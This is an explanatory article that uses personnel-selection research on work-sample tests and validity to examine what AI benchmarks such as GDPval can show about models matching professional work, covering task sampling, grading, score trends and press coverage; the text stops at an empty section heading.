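# What personnel selection science says about benchmarks claiming AI matches professional work

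## Work-sample tests and how psychologists judge them

Several AI benchmarks now test systems on tasks from professional jobs. The system produces a deliverable, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a design, and a grader compares it with what a human professional produced for the same task. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark works this way. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026), which announced a new language model, reported that graders judged the model's deliverable better than the professional's, or as good, in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons ("wins or ties"). The announcement, subtitled "A new class of intelligence for real work", described the tasks as "well-specified knowledge work across 44 occupations".

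Getting from the first of those phrases to the second takes a good deal of inference, of a kind employers know well. An employer who needs a bookkeeper can give every applicant the same box of receipts, ask for a balanced ledger, and have an experienced bookkeeper mark the results. The ledger matters to the employer only as far as it predicts the applicant's work next year. Personnel psychologists, who study how organizations select staff, have spent decades finding out when such predictions hold. Anyone who draws conclusions about jobs from a benchmark score is making a similar prediction from a limited set of finished tasks.

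### Tests made of work

In a work-sample test, a candidate performs tasks from the job under standard conditions, and assessors score the result. *Work Samples as Measures of Performance* (Smith, 1991), a review for the US National Research Council, describes a test that Campion built in 1972 for maintenance mechanics at a food-processing company. The mechanics installed pulleys and belts, took apart and repaired a gearbox, installed and aligned a motor, and pressed a metal sleeve into a sprocket and reamed it to fit a shaft. Campion divided each task into its steps.

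Employers can test office work in the same way. *Work Samples and Simulations*, a guide from the US Office of Personnel Management, gives the example of applicants for an administrative assistant job who transcribe an internal memo on a word processor, at a workstation like the one they would use in the job. An assessor can count the errors. In other exercises, such as a role-play with an angry customer, the assessor watches how the applicant behaves. GDPval resembles the memo exercise because the grader sees the finished product.

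OPM advises using work-sample tests only where applicants should already have the skill on the day they start, because the tests reveal little about what someone could learn. A test may also cover only part of a job. *Job Simulations* (2009), a U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board review of federal hiring, points out that a clerical applicant who types a good memo may still be bad with customers. It also warns that work samples suit long tasks poorly, and it recommends using job simulations as one assessment in a series.

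### Samples and signs

Many selection tests predict job performance indirectly. An employer hiring a mechanic might give applicants a written test of mechanical comprehension or general intelligence, on the theory that a high score indicates an underlying ability that will later show in their repairs. According to Smith, Wernimont and Campbell complained in 1968 that psychologists were using tests as "signs, or indicators of predispositions to behave in certain ways", when they could have been collecting samples of the behavior itself.

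They argue that past performance is the best predictor of future performance because people are fairly consistent. An employer should therefore search an applicant's work history for specific instances of the behavior the job requires. If there are none, the employer can create one with a work sample or a simulation. Both kinds of evidence require far fewer assumptions than an intelligence test. To predict how well someone will repair a gearbox from an intelligence test, an employer must assume that the test measures intelligence, that intelligence matters for repairing gearboxes, and that it matters more than whatever the test missed.

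Similarity may not be the whole explanation, and Smith collects several others. A complex task requires people to combine their abilities in ways that an employer might miss by adding up separate aptitude scores. It also brings out a person's working habits. It may favor people with experience, whatever their aptitude, and a test that looks like the job may motivate people who want the job. These explanations all concern human beings. A mechanic who aligns a motor well in the test will bring the same habits and years of practice to the factory floor. The 1968 argument does not show whether an AI system that produces a good deliverable also has other qualities like these.

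Even for people, the evidence is mixed enough to justify checking each test. In Campion's study, mechanics who did better on the work sample also tended to get better evaluations from their supervisors for use of tools, accuracy and overall mechanical ability, while none of the paper-and-pencil tests had a statistically significant relation to those evaluations. But *The Predictive Validity of a Work Sample* (1977), a laboratory study, found that a work sample predicted performance only about as well as two paper-and-pencil tests. Smith also describes a test that closely resembled the job but failed to predict earnings. In 1971 Inskeep had sewing-machine operators align pieces of cloth and clip them together, thread needles, and stitch a pattern on a slowed-down production machine, all tasks modeled on shirt-making. Their scores had practically no relation to what they earned at piece rates.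 Inskeep offered no explanation, but Smith suspects that earnings were a poor measure of performance.

### The vocabulary of testing

Suppose an office hires administrative assistants with the memo exercise, and a year later asks a supervisor to rate each of them. The memo score is the **predictor**, the information available at the time of hiring. The supervisor's rating is the **criterion**, the outcome that the test should predict. The studies in Smith's review also used output, training grades, salary and promotions as criteria, and the sewing-machine case shows how much the choice can matter.

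**Reliability** is the degree to which a score would stay the same with other graders, other tasks or another occasion. If two assessors count different numbers of errors in the same memo, or an applicant does well on Monday's memo and badly on Thursday's, the score is unreliable. A highly reliable score can still be useless, for example if assessors agree perfectly on the number of typing errors but typing hardly matters in the job.

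The **validity coefficient** is the correlation, across test-takers, between test scores and the criterion. A value of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Here are five invented hires, with 5 as the best rank:

| Hire | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on the memo test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank by the supervisor | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

To get the coefficient, take each hire's distance from the average rank of 3 on the test, multiply it by the same hire's distance from 3 on the supervisor's list, and add up the products. The total is 3. Perfect agreement would give 10, so the coefficient is 0.3. That is a loose relation: the supervisor's favorite, C, came in the middle on the test, and D, the second-best on the test, came second from the bottom with the supervisor. Yet the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board describes 0.3 or higher as generally desirable for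 employee assessment. An employer who fills many posts gains from a modest tilt in the odds, even though the test will often be wrong about individuals. (Real studies need far more than five people, and usually correlate scores instead of ranks.)

Two kinds of evidence can support a test. The first concerns **content validity**, which is how well the test's tasks represent the work a claim is about. This evidence comes mainly from job analysis (the systematic study of what a job consists of) and from the judgment of people who know the work. The memo exercise has good content validity for a claim about typing memos but poor validity for a claim about the whole job of an administrative assistant.

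**Criterion-related validity** is the statistical relation between the scores and the criterion. The office can test its present staff and compare their scores with their existing appraisals, or it can test applicants, hire some, and compare their scores with their later appraisals. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board says organizations should aim for criterion-related validity, but notes that content validity is easier to achieve and therefore popular with federal agencies. Benchmark developers face the same temptation, because experts can vouch for the realism of a set of tasks within weeks, but this is evidence only of content validity.

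The criterion also cannot be a second test. Smith cites a 1982 review in which Robertson and Kandola found high correlations between short work samples and longer, similar ones. They cautioned that such correlations may show reliability more than validity, because someone still has to infer job performance from the longer test. By the same reasoning, if two work benchmarks rank AI models in the same order, their agreement is weak evidence that either predicts performance at work.

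### Validity as a property of a claim

Most measurement theorists now think it is a mistake to call a test itself valid or invalid, as this section has done so far. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argued that validity belongs to the meaning people give to a score and the actions they base on it, and he applied this explicitly to work samples. In the memo exercise, the evidence may support the conclusion that an applicant can type an accurate memo without showing whether the applicant will make a good assistant. The American professional associations for education research, psychology and educational measurement officially take the same position. Their joint *Standards*, quoted in Shepard's *Evaluating test validity* (2016), define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use.

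Messick named two ways the interpretation of a test score can go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out important parts of what it should measure, as the memo exercise leaves out customers. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores go up or down for reasons unrelated to what the test should measure. Such reasons can make a test too hard, as when a test of subject knowledge contains needlessly difficult prose, or too easy. Messick's example of the latter is a sight-reading exercise in which some of the musicians have already practiced the piece. An AI system trained on a benchmark task, or on one very similar to it, would have a similar advantage.

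Not everyone accepts this account. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, takes up the complaint that it spreads validity over so many considerations, including the ethical consequences of using a test, that it is hard to tell where validity is established. He adds that the account gives little help in working out what a test measures. For abstract capabilities such as reasoning, he prefers the approach of Cronbach and Meehl, who in 1955 defined a psychological quality by its expected relations to other qualities and measurements. Under this approach, researchers should spell out what else a good reasoner ought to be good at before they build a reasoning benchmark, and then check whether those expectations hold.

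The objection seems weaker for professional work than for reasoning. Job analysts can watch what an administrative assistant does and write it down, so a claim about the job refers to something definite. The objection is stronger when people treat a score as proof of a general quality that nobody has defined, such as "expert-level ability".

### From a deliverable to a claim about a job

If validity belongs to claims, checking it means writing out the reasoning behind a claim and looking for evidence at every step. The best-developed version of this procedure is in Kane's (2013) *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, which distinguishes four inferences: from a performance to a score, from that score to the wider set of tasks it stands for, from there to performance outside the test, and finally to a decision. As Kane wrote with Crooks and Cohen in an earlier paper, quoted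 by Lane (1999), "the overall argument is only as strong as its weakest link", so strong evidence at one step cannot make up for a gap at another.

For a benchmark of professional work, the chain of inference runs from the deliverable to a grade, from many grades to an average score, from the average to competence in an occupation, and from competence to performance in the job. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examines a GDPval task that illustrates these steps. The model acts as a federal grants manager and must produce a risk assessment tool, a document reviewers would use to judge grant applicants.

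*Deliverable to grade.* The grade has to reflect what the work required, and competent graders should largely agree on it. Hua and colleagues found that the 54-point scoring guide GDPval's designers published for the task covers formatting, headings, length, topics and citations of the relevant federal rules, but doesn't check whether the tool works for every type of applicant, as the instructions required. An expert who compared the two documents as wholes might well notice the omission, but a grader who kept to the guide would have no reason to deduct a point for it.

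*Grades to average score.* An average score is informative about other tasks only if the benchmark's tasks are a fair sample and there are enough of them. Messick saw an inherent conflict between depth and coverage in all tests of this type. Realistic tasks take a long time, so a test that examines each one in depth can cover only a narrow part of the field.

Inferring competence in an occupation from an average score depends on content validity. The tasks must cover the important parts of a grants manager's work, including any that don't produce a file. The score is also pooled, so the rate in any one occupation could be much lower than the 84.9% across all 44.

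*Competence to performance in the job.* In a real grants office, somebody would have to approve the tool, file it, and fit it into the review process. The GDPval task ends before any of that. Hua and colleagues treat this as a limit on what anyone may conclude, not as a flaw in GDPval, because its designers never claimed to test those steps. They hold that the expert comparisons support a claim about the quality of a deliverable on a separate task, but not about competence across the whole grant review workflow. That broader claim would need evidence from grants offices that had used the system.

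## How the benchmarks turn professional work into a score

To build GDPval, OpenAI's researchers started with the sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product, chose occupations within those sectors, and recruited experienced people from those occupations to write tasks based on their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2026).

### Choosing the occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues selected the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of GDP. In each sector, they ranked occupations by total wages (roughly, the number of workers times their average pay) and took the top five that were "predominantly digital". Retail has only four, so the total is 44 occupations. Together, people in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year.

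To decide which occupations were digital, the researchers used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label each task manual or digital. Then they weighted the tasks by frequency, importance and relevance, and kept an occupation if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the weighted total.

In practice, "digital" meant little more than "not physical". Registered nurses scored 81%. For counter and rental clerks, GPT-4o labeled answering the telephone and advising customers on the care of merchandise as digital, but greeting customers and discussing what they want to rent as manual. The clerks scored 64%, which was enough to be included. If the model had labeled the advice to customers as manual too, they would have scored 57% and been excluded from the benchmark.

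A personnel psychologist might call this a coarse job analysis. A job analysis normally determines what a test must contain, but this one mostly determined which occupations to test. The experts supplied the content, and the researchers then matched it to O*NET's task lists.

GDPval uses wages to select occupations but not to weight them in the score. Each occupation has 30 tasks in the full set and five in the smaller set used for the paper's results. US general and operations managers earn a total of $477 billion a year and concierges $1.8 billion, yet the two occupations count equally. The headline rate could therefore differ a good deal from an average weighted by wages, which gave the benchmark its economic rationale.

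### Writing the tasks

Experts needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and averaged 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. About one applicant in ten was accepted. Each occupation had at least five experts, and most lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

A GDPval task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable. The same expert produces both, and the deliverable is either a real piece of past work or something constructed to resemble one. When an employer has 50 applicants type the same memo, the assessor sees the whole range of human results, from excellent to very poor. GDPval has only one human result per task, produced by a carefully selected expert. An AI system that "ties with a professional" has matched that one document. The comparison doesn't show whether the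 system did better or worse than most people in the occupation would have done.

Each task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. A generalist checked that it met the project's requirements. Someone from the occupation judged whether it was representative and whether a colleague could complete it with the information given. Another reviewer then worked with the writer until the task was good enough. OpenAI's models also flagged submissions that did not seem to belong to the occupation, were not done mainly on a computer, or looked as if they would take only five minutes.

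The result was 1,320 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues report that a task takes an expert seven hours on average (8.6 in their appendix), but a few very long tasks raise the average, and half take four hours or less. The task writers estimated these times, and reviewers checked them. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks as the "gold subset", and the paper's scores come from those.

### From a prompt to a verdict

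Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' *GDPval* conference poster (2026) reproduces one of the public tasks in full. The AI system takes the role of a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club has a secondary membership that lets incoming members stay on the property while they buy or build a house there, and the concierges manage the reservations. The system must produce a standard operating procedure, as a PDF, that shows the team how to enter a reservation correctly. The document should include screenshots, look professionally branded, and work in print and on a screen.

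The request comes with two Word files, one containing the steps for making a reservation and the other containing the screenshots. A real concierge given this assignment might first have to work out the procedure, perhaps by asking whoever usually makes the reservations. In the benchmark the procedure is provided, so the only work left is to turn the material into a clear and attractive document.

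The grader, who also comes from the occupation, receives the request, the reference files and two unlabeled PDFs, one by the human expert and one by a model. The grader picks the PDF that better fulfills the request, or rates them equally good, and writes a justification. Each comparison takes over an hour on average.

In the paper, each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. That makes nine verdicts per task and 1,980 per model. Suppose that on the concierge task the graders preferred the model's PDF four times, called it a tie twice, and preferred the human's three times. The win-or-tie rate for the task would be six out of nine, or 67%, and the clear-win rate would be four out of nine, or 44%. The published score is the average over all the comparisons.

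The graders could sometimes guess which deliverable was made by AI. The researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the style or content. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

Public GDPval tasks also come with scoring guides, like the 54-point one for the grants manager's task. EvalScope, a software tool for running benchmarks, reproduces part of another guide, which gives two points if the deliverable is an Excel workbook named "Sample" and five for overall formatting and style. The published scores are not totals of these points. Experts trained in rubric writing drafted the guides, and another expert from the occupation reviewed them. Patwardhan and colleagues supply the guides to an automated grader, a version of GPT-5 that they trained to predict what human experts would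 choose. They offer it as a cheaper substitute for human graders but still recommend using humans.

A loss can mean anything from a slightly thinner report to a dangerous mistake, so the researchers asked other experts to review the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. The most common judgment was that its deliverable was acceptable but weaker than the human one. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", with roughly 3% in the worst category, which covers things like a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In another 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5 should have won. An employer would care a lot about that 3% of catastrophic ratings, but a catastrophic deliverable counts the same as a slightly disappointing one in the win-or-tie rate.

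### Conditions of the test

Work-sample tests are supposed to assess every candidate under the same conditions. GDPval did this only loosely. It ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through the companies' own chat products, because these handled files better, and ran OpenAI's models through a programming interface with web search, a code tool and extra software installed. The aim of seeing each model at its best was sensible, but it means that a GDPval score describes a model together with the software around it.

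A model's score depends partly on its prompt, its tools and how much computation it can use. GPT-5 often produced PDFs with black squares in place of characters, and slides with broken layouts. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a longer prompt that told it to convert its documents into images and inspect them before submitting, gave it somewhat better internet access, and had a second copy of GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts. The model then looked at its own work in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Letting it reason for longer raised the win rate by up to six points.

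OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on shortened GDPval prompts. These averaged 42% of their original length and left out details such as where to find the relevant data in the reference files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. This experiment is probably more useful to an employer than the headline score, since bosses and clients rarely write instructions as complete as GDPval's, but OpenAI has not made it a regular part of the benchmark.

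OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the post that introduced GDPval, reports that the company trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether its score on the benchmark would improve, and it did. The higher score could mean that the model got better at professional documents in general, or only that it learned what GDPval's graders like, much as Messick's musicians had already practiced the sight-reading piece. OpenAI did not publish results that would show which explanation is right.

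Outsiders can only partly check this. In the blog post *GDPVAL*, amaarora (2025), a developer who tried to reproduce the results, complained that OpenAI had released neither the other 1,100 tasks nor the full harness, the software that gives a model files and lets it use tools. He had to build his own harness.

### The scores so far

| Published | Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 47.6% |
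| December 2025 | GPT-5, for comparison | 38.8% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 67.3% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 80.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

The paper's 2026 text doesn't include these results and still lists Claude Opus 4.1 as the best model, at 47.6%. Patwardhan and colleagues described this as "just over half" of the tasks in the 2025 version and later corrected it to "just under half". The conference poster has newer results, with the top model at roughly 74%, in line with the GPT-5.2 Pro figure.

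The largest jump came in December 2025, and more than half of it came from ties. An appendix to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports clear wins separately, at 35.5% for GPT-5 and 49.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Subtracting these from the combined scores shows that ties rose from about 3% of comparisons to about 21%. Of the 32 points gained, 14 came from deliverables that graders preferred to the human's and 18 from deliverables that they found equally good. GPT-5.2 Thinking still won far more often than it lost (about 50% to 29%), which supports OpenAI's statement that it outperforms the professionals on these tasks. But its 70.9% score includes ties, so reading it as the share of tasks on which the AI did better overstates that share by 21 points.

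Counting only clear wins, rather than wins or ties, also widens GPT-5.2 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 Thinking from three points to ten. Some of the progress since GPT-5 came from tools rather than the model, because OpenAI notes that GPT-5.2 Thinking had ones in ChatGPT that GPT-5 had lacked.

In December OpenAI attributed the verdicts to "expert human judges". Its April 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5 gives the 84.9% without saying who graded. In the announcement's table, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, below the standard version, even though OpenAI offers Pro for harder and higher-accuracy work. Either the extra effort does not help on tasks like these, or differences of two or three points mean little at this level.

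OpenAI reported no GDPval score in its next two major launches. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, includes a variant called GDPval-AA in its table of professional benchmarks, but not GDPval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, has neither. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) called the omission odd, because OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence in terms of economically valuable work and GDPval is its own measure of such work. OpenAI gave no reason in either announcement. The score had already reached 84.9%, which left little room for improvement, and human grading is expensive, but there is no evidence that either was the reason.

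### Variants, and what each compares

GDPval-AA comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently. It keeps the idea of comparing two deliverables but removes the people. An AI model does the grading, and both deliverables come from AI systems. The results are Elo ratings, a method from chess in which a player gains points by beating opponents, and gains more by beating strong ones. Only the difference between two ratings carries information. On the usual scale, if one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

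1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In OpenAI's July table, which uses the second version of GDPval-AA, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,759.6, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,747.8 and GPT-5.5 with 1,493.7. Fable 5's 12-point lead means graders should prefer it to GPT-5.6 Sol about 52% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's 254-point lead over GPT-5.5 means they should prefer it about 81% of the time.

None of these numbers represents a human professional's work. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% against human experts and 1,493.7 against other models, but this doesn't show that a model rated 250 points higher is far beyond the experts. AI graders could prefer Sol's documents for qualities that a human grader would ignore, and without human deliverables in the comparison, we can't tell whether the models are moving further ahead of people or only of each other. GDPval-AA is a reasonable way to rank models, but it can't by itself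 support a claim that AI matches professional work. Results from such a test can't be converted into GDPval scores either. According to the EvalScope documentation, results from a custom AI judge on the public tasks are not official.

Artificial Analysis also runs AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of realistic office tasks that rates presentation separately. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks*, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest presentation rating of any model but trailed Fable 5 in the overall ranking. GDPval graders give a single verdict on appearance and substance together, so a difference like this would appear only in their written justifications, not in the win-or-tie rate. When Patwardhan and colleagues sorted those justifications, they found that Claude Opus 4.1 owed much of its lead in 2025 to formatting and slide layout.

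Agents' Last Exam tests what OpenAI describes as long-running professional workflows across 55 fields, rather than single documents. OpenAI reports a percentage for each model, with no human score for comparison. GPT-6 Astra scored highest in the September table, at 59.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 55.5%. The scores also depend on test conditions. Claude Fable 5 scored 40.5% in July and 48.7% in September. In September, OpenAI reported each model's best result at any level of reasoning effort, which may explain part of the difference.

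APEX-Agents, like GDPval, uses tasks that experts devised, whereas the Remote Labor Index uses real projects. Epoch AI, a research group, draws this distinction in a comparison of benchmarks that measure economic value, and considers the real projects more realistic. An expert who invents a benchmark task knows that a stranger must be able to finish it from the files provided, and will tend to leave out whatever cannot be put in a file.

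These scores cannot be compared directly. A model could score 85% on GDPval, 59% on Agents' Last Exam and 1,750 on GDPval-AA without contradiction, because the first is a success rate against one human document per task, the second is a score on longer workflows, and the third is a rating relative to other models.

### What OpenAI claims, and what others report

OpenAI has made stronger claims in its product launches than in its research. When it introduced GDPval, it wrote that the best models were "approaching the quality of work produced by industry experts". Three months later it called GPT-5.2 Thinking "our first model that performs at or above a human expert level". Both claims concern well-specified tasks, a phrase the second announcement uses. That announcement also calls the human experts "top industry professionals", which goes beyond the evidence. They had good careers and passed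 a demanding selection, but nobody measured how they ranked in their occupations.

The paper and the 2025 post contain most of the disclaimers. GDPval leaves out manual work and any task that requires extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. A model gets one attempt and no feedback. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who might have to talk to the client before deciding that a legal brief is the right thing to write. The company wrote that most jobs are "more than just a collection of tasks".

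Patwardhan and colleagues also narrowed their claims as they revised the paper. The 2025 abstract presented GDPval as a test of "real-world economically valuable tasks", which the 2026 version changed to "digital knowledge-work tasks". They also added an ethics statement that warns against "premature claims about job replacement" and says the results are not meant to justify decisions about hiring, firing, promotion or pay. Psychologists developed work-sample tests for those decisions.

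Their treatment of speed is a good example of how much a qualification can matter. OpenAI's 2025 post said that models could complete GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, and added that this left out human oversight. The paper contains an estimate of what the oversight costs. An expert takes 404 minutes on average to do one of the public tasks, and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Suppose the expert lets GPT-5 try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally whenever the model's version isn't good enough. GPT-5 needs less than five minutes, and the researchers use its win rate of 39% as the chance that its work is acceptable. The expected time is then

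5 + 109 + (1 − 0.39) × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

An expert who checks the AI's work finishes about 1.12 times as fast as without AI. If nobody checks it, the figure is 90 times. With GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of its comparisons, the expert would have been better off working alone. The estimate is pessimistic in that a deliverable that loses to an expert's may still be usable, but optimistic in that it ignores the harm from catastrophic mistakes. Newer models with higher win rates would save more time, but the time spent reviewing would still limit the gain.

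Press reports kept some of these qualifications and dropped others. The Decoder explained in 2025 that experts had judged the deliverables in blind tests as better, as good or worse, and that the best models matched or beat the human in about half of the tasks. Fortune (2025) wrote that GPT-5.2 had done particularly well on "complicated professional tasks", where OpenAI had written "well-specified". A task can be both, but Fortune's phrase suggests that the model had more to work out for itself. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported GPT-5.5's 84.9% as a record on a test of the "ability to complete economically valuable tasks across 44 fields". A reader could easily take this to mean that the model completes 85% of such tasks, but the number is the rate at which its deliverables won or tied against human ones. TechRepublic described GDPval as OpenAI's "flagship test for occupational performance", although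 GDPval's graders judge only documents and other files.

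## Which tasks are sampled and what they can stand for

GDPval's public set has five tasks for each of 44 occupations, including registered nurses and concierges. Anyone who draws a conclusion about an occupation from this set has to assume that its five tasks represent everything else people in it do. Whether they do depends on how the experts chose them and how much the score would have changed with five different tasks.

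### From a job to a test

A psychologist who builds a work-sample test begins by describing the job. The National Academies' *Personnel Selection in the Pattern Evidence Domain of Forensic Science* (2017), the record of a workshop, lists the usual steps in order: job analysis, test development, criterion development, validation, use of the test in hiring, and technical documentation.

In the 1980s, the US military built hands-on tests for more than 20 specialties to check whether its entrance exam predicted performance on the job. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes how Navy researchers made the test for radiomen in their first term of service. They listed 124 tasks by observing the work, consulting experienced supervisors, and reading training documents and two earlier job analyses. Sixteen experts sorted the tasks by similarity, and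 the researchers used the results to derive four groups: preparing and processing messages (69 tasks), setting up equipment (23), maintaining equipment (21) and handling secure messages (11).

Next they surveyed a sample of 1,042 radiomen and supervisors, with a usable return rate of 53%. The survey asked how important each task was to the mission, how much time people spent on it, how complicated it was and how often they got it wrong. The researchers used the ratings to pick 15 critical tasks across the groups, and experts then replaced four with tasks they considered more appropriate.

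A sample of 15 tasks in strict proportion to the groups would have had about eight on messages, three on setting up equipment, three on maintaining it, and one on secure messages. Test builders often depart from such proportions, for example to include a rare task that would be disastrous to get wrong. Anyone with the full task list and ratings can see these departures and dispute them.

The standard professional guidance is the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*, from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP). The American Psychological Association approved the fifth edition in 2018. Under the Principles, an employer who relies on content validity has to show a strong link between the test's content and the important work of the job, usually through a job analysis. The Principles are not law, but courts have deferred to them in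 employment cases, according to the California State Personnel Board. Under a similar checklist from the US Department of the Interior, the tasks in an assessment should resemble those in the job analysis, and experts should link every competency the assessment measures to at least one task.

Even with a job analysis, experts can choose an unrepresentative sample. The National Research Council compared 22 radioman tasks that experts had selected with the full list of 124. On average, about 60% of radiomen had performed a selected task, against 36% for the full list. That gap is about five times the standard error, so random selection would almost never produce it. Experts may have favored common tasks because people judge how typical something is by how easily they remember it, and they remember what they do often. The selected tasks were also slightly less complicated than average. Expert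 panels in the Army and the Navy also disagreed substantially about which tasks were important.

The committee behind the report therefore preferred stratified random sampling, in which researchers divide the tasks into groups and draw at random from each. Every task then has a known chance of selection, so researchers can draw statistical conclusions about the whole job. Only the Marine Corps adopted random sampling. The other services worried that a random draw of 15 tasks might miss essential parts of a job, or produce a test that Congress didn't think resembled the job. As a compromise, the committee suggested having a computer draw many samples, discarding the unrepresentative ones, and letting experts choose among the rest or veto a few.

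### How much of the work GDPval covers

GDPval's designers had a job analysis, O*NET, but used it at a different stage from the Navy. Experts first wrote tasks from their own experience and then classified them against O*NET's list of tasks for their occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues say they aimed for broad and representative coverage, but they describe no quotas by importance or frequency. The sample therefore depends partly on what work these experts had done, and probably on what they could turn into a self-contained assignment with files they were free to share.

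The paper reports how much of O*NET the 220 public tasks cover:

| O*NET list | Entries | Covered by GDPval | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 35 | 25 | 71.4% |
| Work activities | 41 | 26 | 63.4% |
| Tasks | 1,470 | 208 | 14.15% |

O*NET's work activities are very general, such as getting information or working with computers. A nurse's task and an accountant's task can involve the same activity, and most GDPval tasks involve several. Coverage of 63.4% supports the claim that GDPval as a whole involves many kinds of activity. It does not show that the five tasks for accountants cover most of what accountants do, because an activity counts as covered if it appears in any of the 220 tasks, which span all 44 occupations. According to the paper's introduction, OpenAI sourced the full set of 1,320 tasks to cover the majority of work activities "for each occupation", but figures pooled across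 occupations cannot confirm this stronger claim.

An O*NET task is much more specific. One for accountants is preparing adjusting journal entries. The 1,470 tasks are presumably those of the 44 occupations, since O*NET lists thousands more. That makes about 33 per occupation, of which GDPval covers fewer than five on average. For a conclusion about accountants or nurses, 14% is the relevant figure. Some of the missing tasks are physical, which GDPval doesn't claim to test. But even if only 60% of the 1,470 tasks were digital, which is the minimum for including an occupation, GDPval would cover at most about 24% of the digital ones.

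A low percentage is normal for a work-sample test. The Navy tested radiomen on 15 tasks, 12% of the 124 on its list. But it had rated all 124 before choosing which to test, and 15 is three times as many tasks as GDPval's public set has for each occupation. The raw percentage also gives every task equal weight, though the tasks GDPval covers could take up half of an accountant's week or a twentieth of it. OpenAI could have estimated that share of time from the O*NET task ratings it had already used to choose the occupations.

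Hua and colleagues warn that a benchmark may be named after a whole profession while sampling only a small fraction of its work. They suggest labeling benchmark tasks by activity, and they grouped O*NET's task statements into 18 activities that recur across occupations, including analysis and record-keeping. The label depends on what the work is for. Someone who compiles a table of figures from several reports may be finishing an analysis or checking an audit, and a table that is good for one purpose may be inadequate for the other. Labels like these would narrow the claims, for example from "matches financial analysts" to "good at analysis tasks with the sources supplied".

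### What the sample leaves out

The military researchers also removed tasks from their lists. All the services except the Marine Corps dropped live fire because of safety or cost. The National Research Council gave the example of a grenade-launcher test that covers everything except whether the soldier can fire a grenade accurately. It accepted that such omissions might be necessary, but wanted test builders to document them and explain them to anyone using the scores.

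The GDPval paper openly lists what its tasks exclude, such as tacit knowledge and communication with other people. These exclusions affect some occupations much more than others. Counter and rental clerks qualified for the benchmark partly because GPT-4o classified telephone calls and advice to customers as digital work. Both involve communication with other people, so the clerks' tasks cannot include some of the work that qualified them. The exclusions leave out less of the work in occupations where people mostly write documents.

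The best evidence in GDPval's favor is the opinion of the experts, who rated how well each task represented work in the occupation. The public tasks averaged 4.50 out of 5, with a median of 5, and the full set averaged 4.43. A technology lawyer with more than 15 years of experience said the legal tasks felt true to practice, with ambiguous facts and business goals mixed in with the legal ones. A nurse praised the tasks in her field for demanding both clinical accuracy and professional formatting.

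These ratings support the claim that the individual tasks are realistic. But experts rated the tasks one at a time, and a set of realistic tasks can still be a poor sample of a job. Five ordinary memos could each earn a 5 as examples of an administrative assistant's work, yet together they would leave out scheduling, answering the phone and receiving visitors. Finding such gaps requires comparing the whole set with a list of what the job involves. The reviewers also came mainly from the same pool of experts as the writers, and tasks were revised until they met the standard, so the high final ratings are not surprising.

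Another omission occurs within each task, so a list of occupational tasks does not reveal it. At work, someone often has to establish what the assignment is before doing it. GPT-5 did worse on prompts cut to 42% of their length, which suggests that defining the assignment is part of the work and that the model's standard score partly reflects work the task writer did.

OpenAI does not report asking any professionals to work from the shortened prompts. The human deliverables came from the people who had written the tasks and knew the context, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse than a person at resolving ambiguity. OpenAI also used an earlier version of the public set, so the experiment's win rates are not comparable with the published ones.

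The original prompts may not be unusually detailed either. Graders rated 89% of them as well-specified, meaning that the instructions matched real-world expectations of clarity and detail, and only 3% as overspecified. This may be because the prompts contain about as much information as an employee would have, though the employee would have picked up much of it from colleagues and earlier projects. If so, an employer who wants similar results from an AI system would have to write that knowledge down, and the benchmark does not count the time this takes.

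### Why different tasks give different scores

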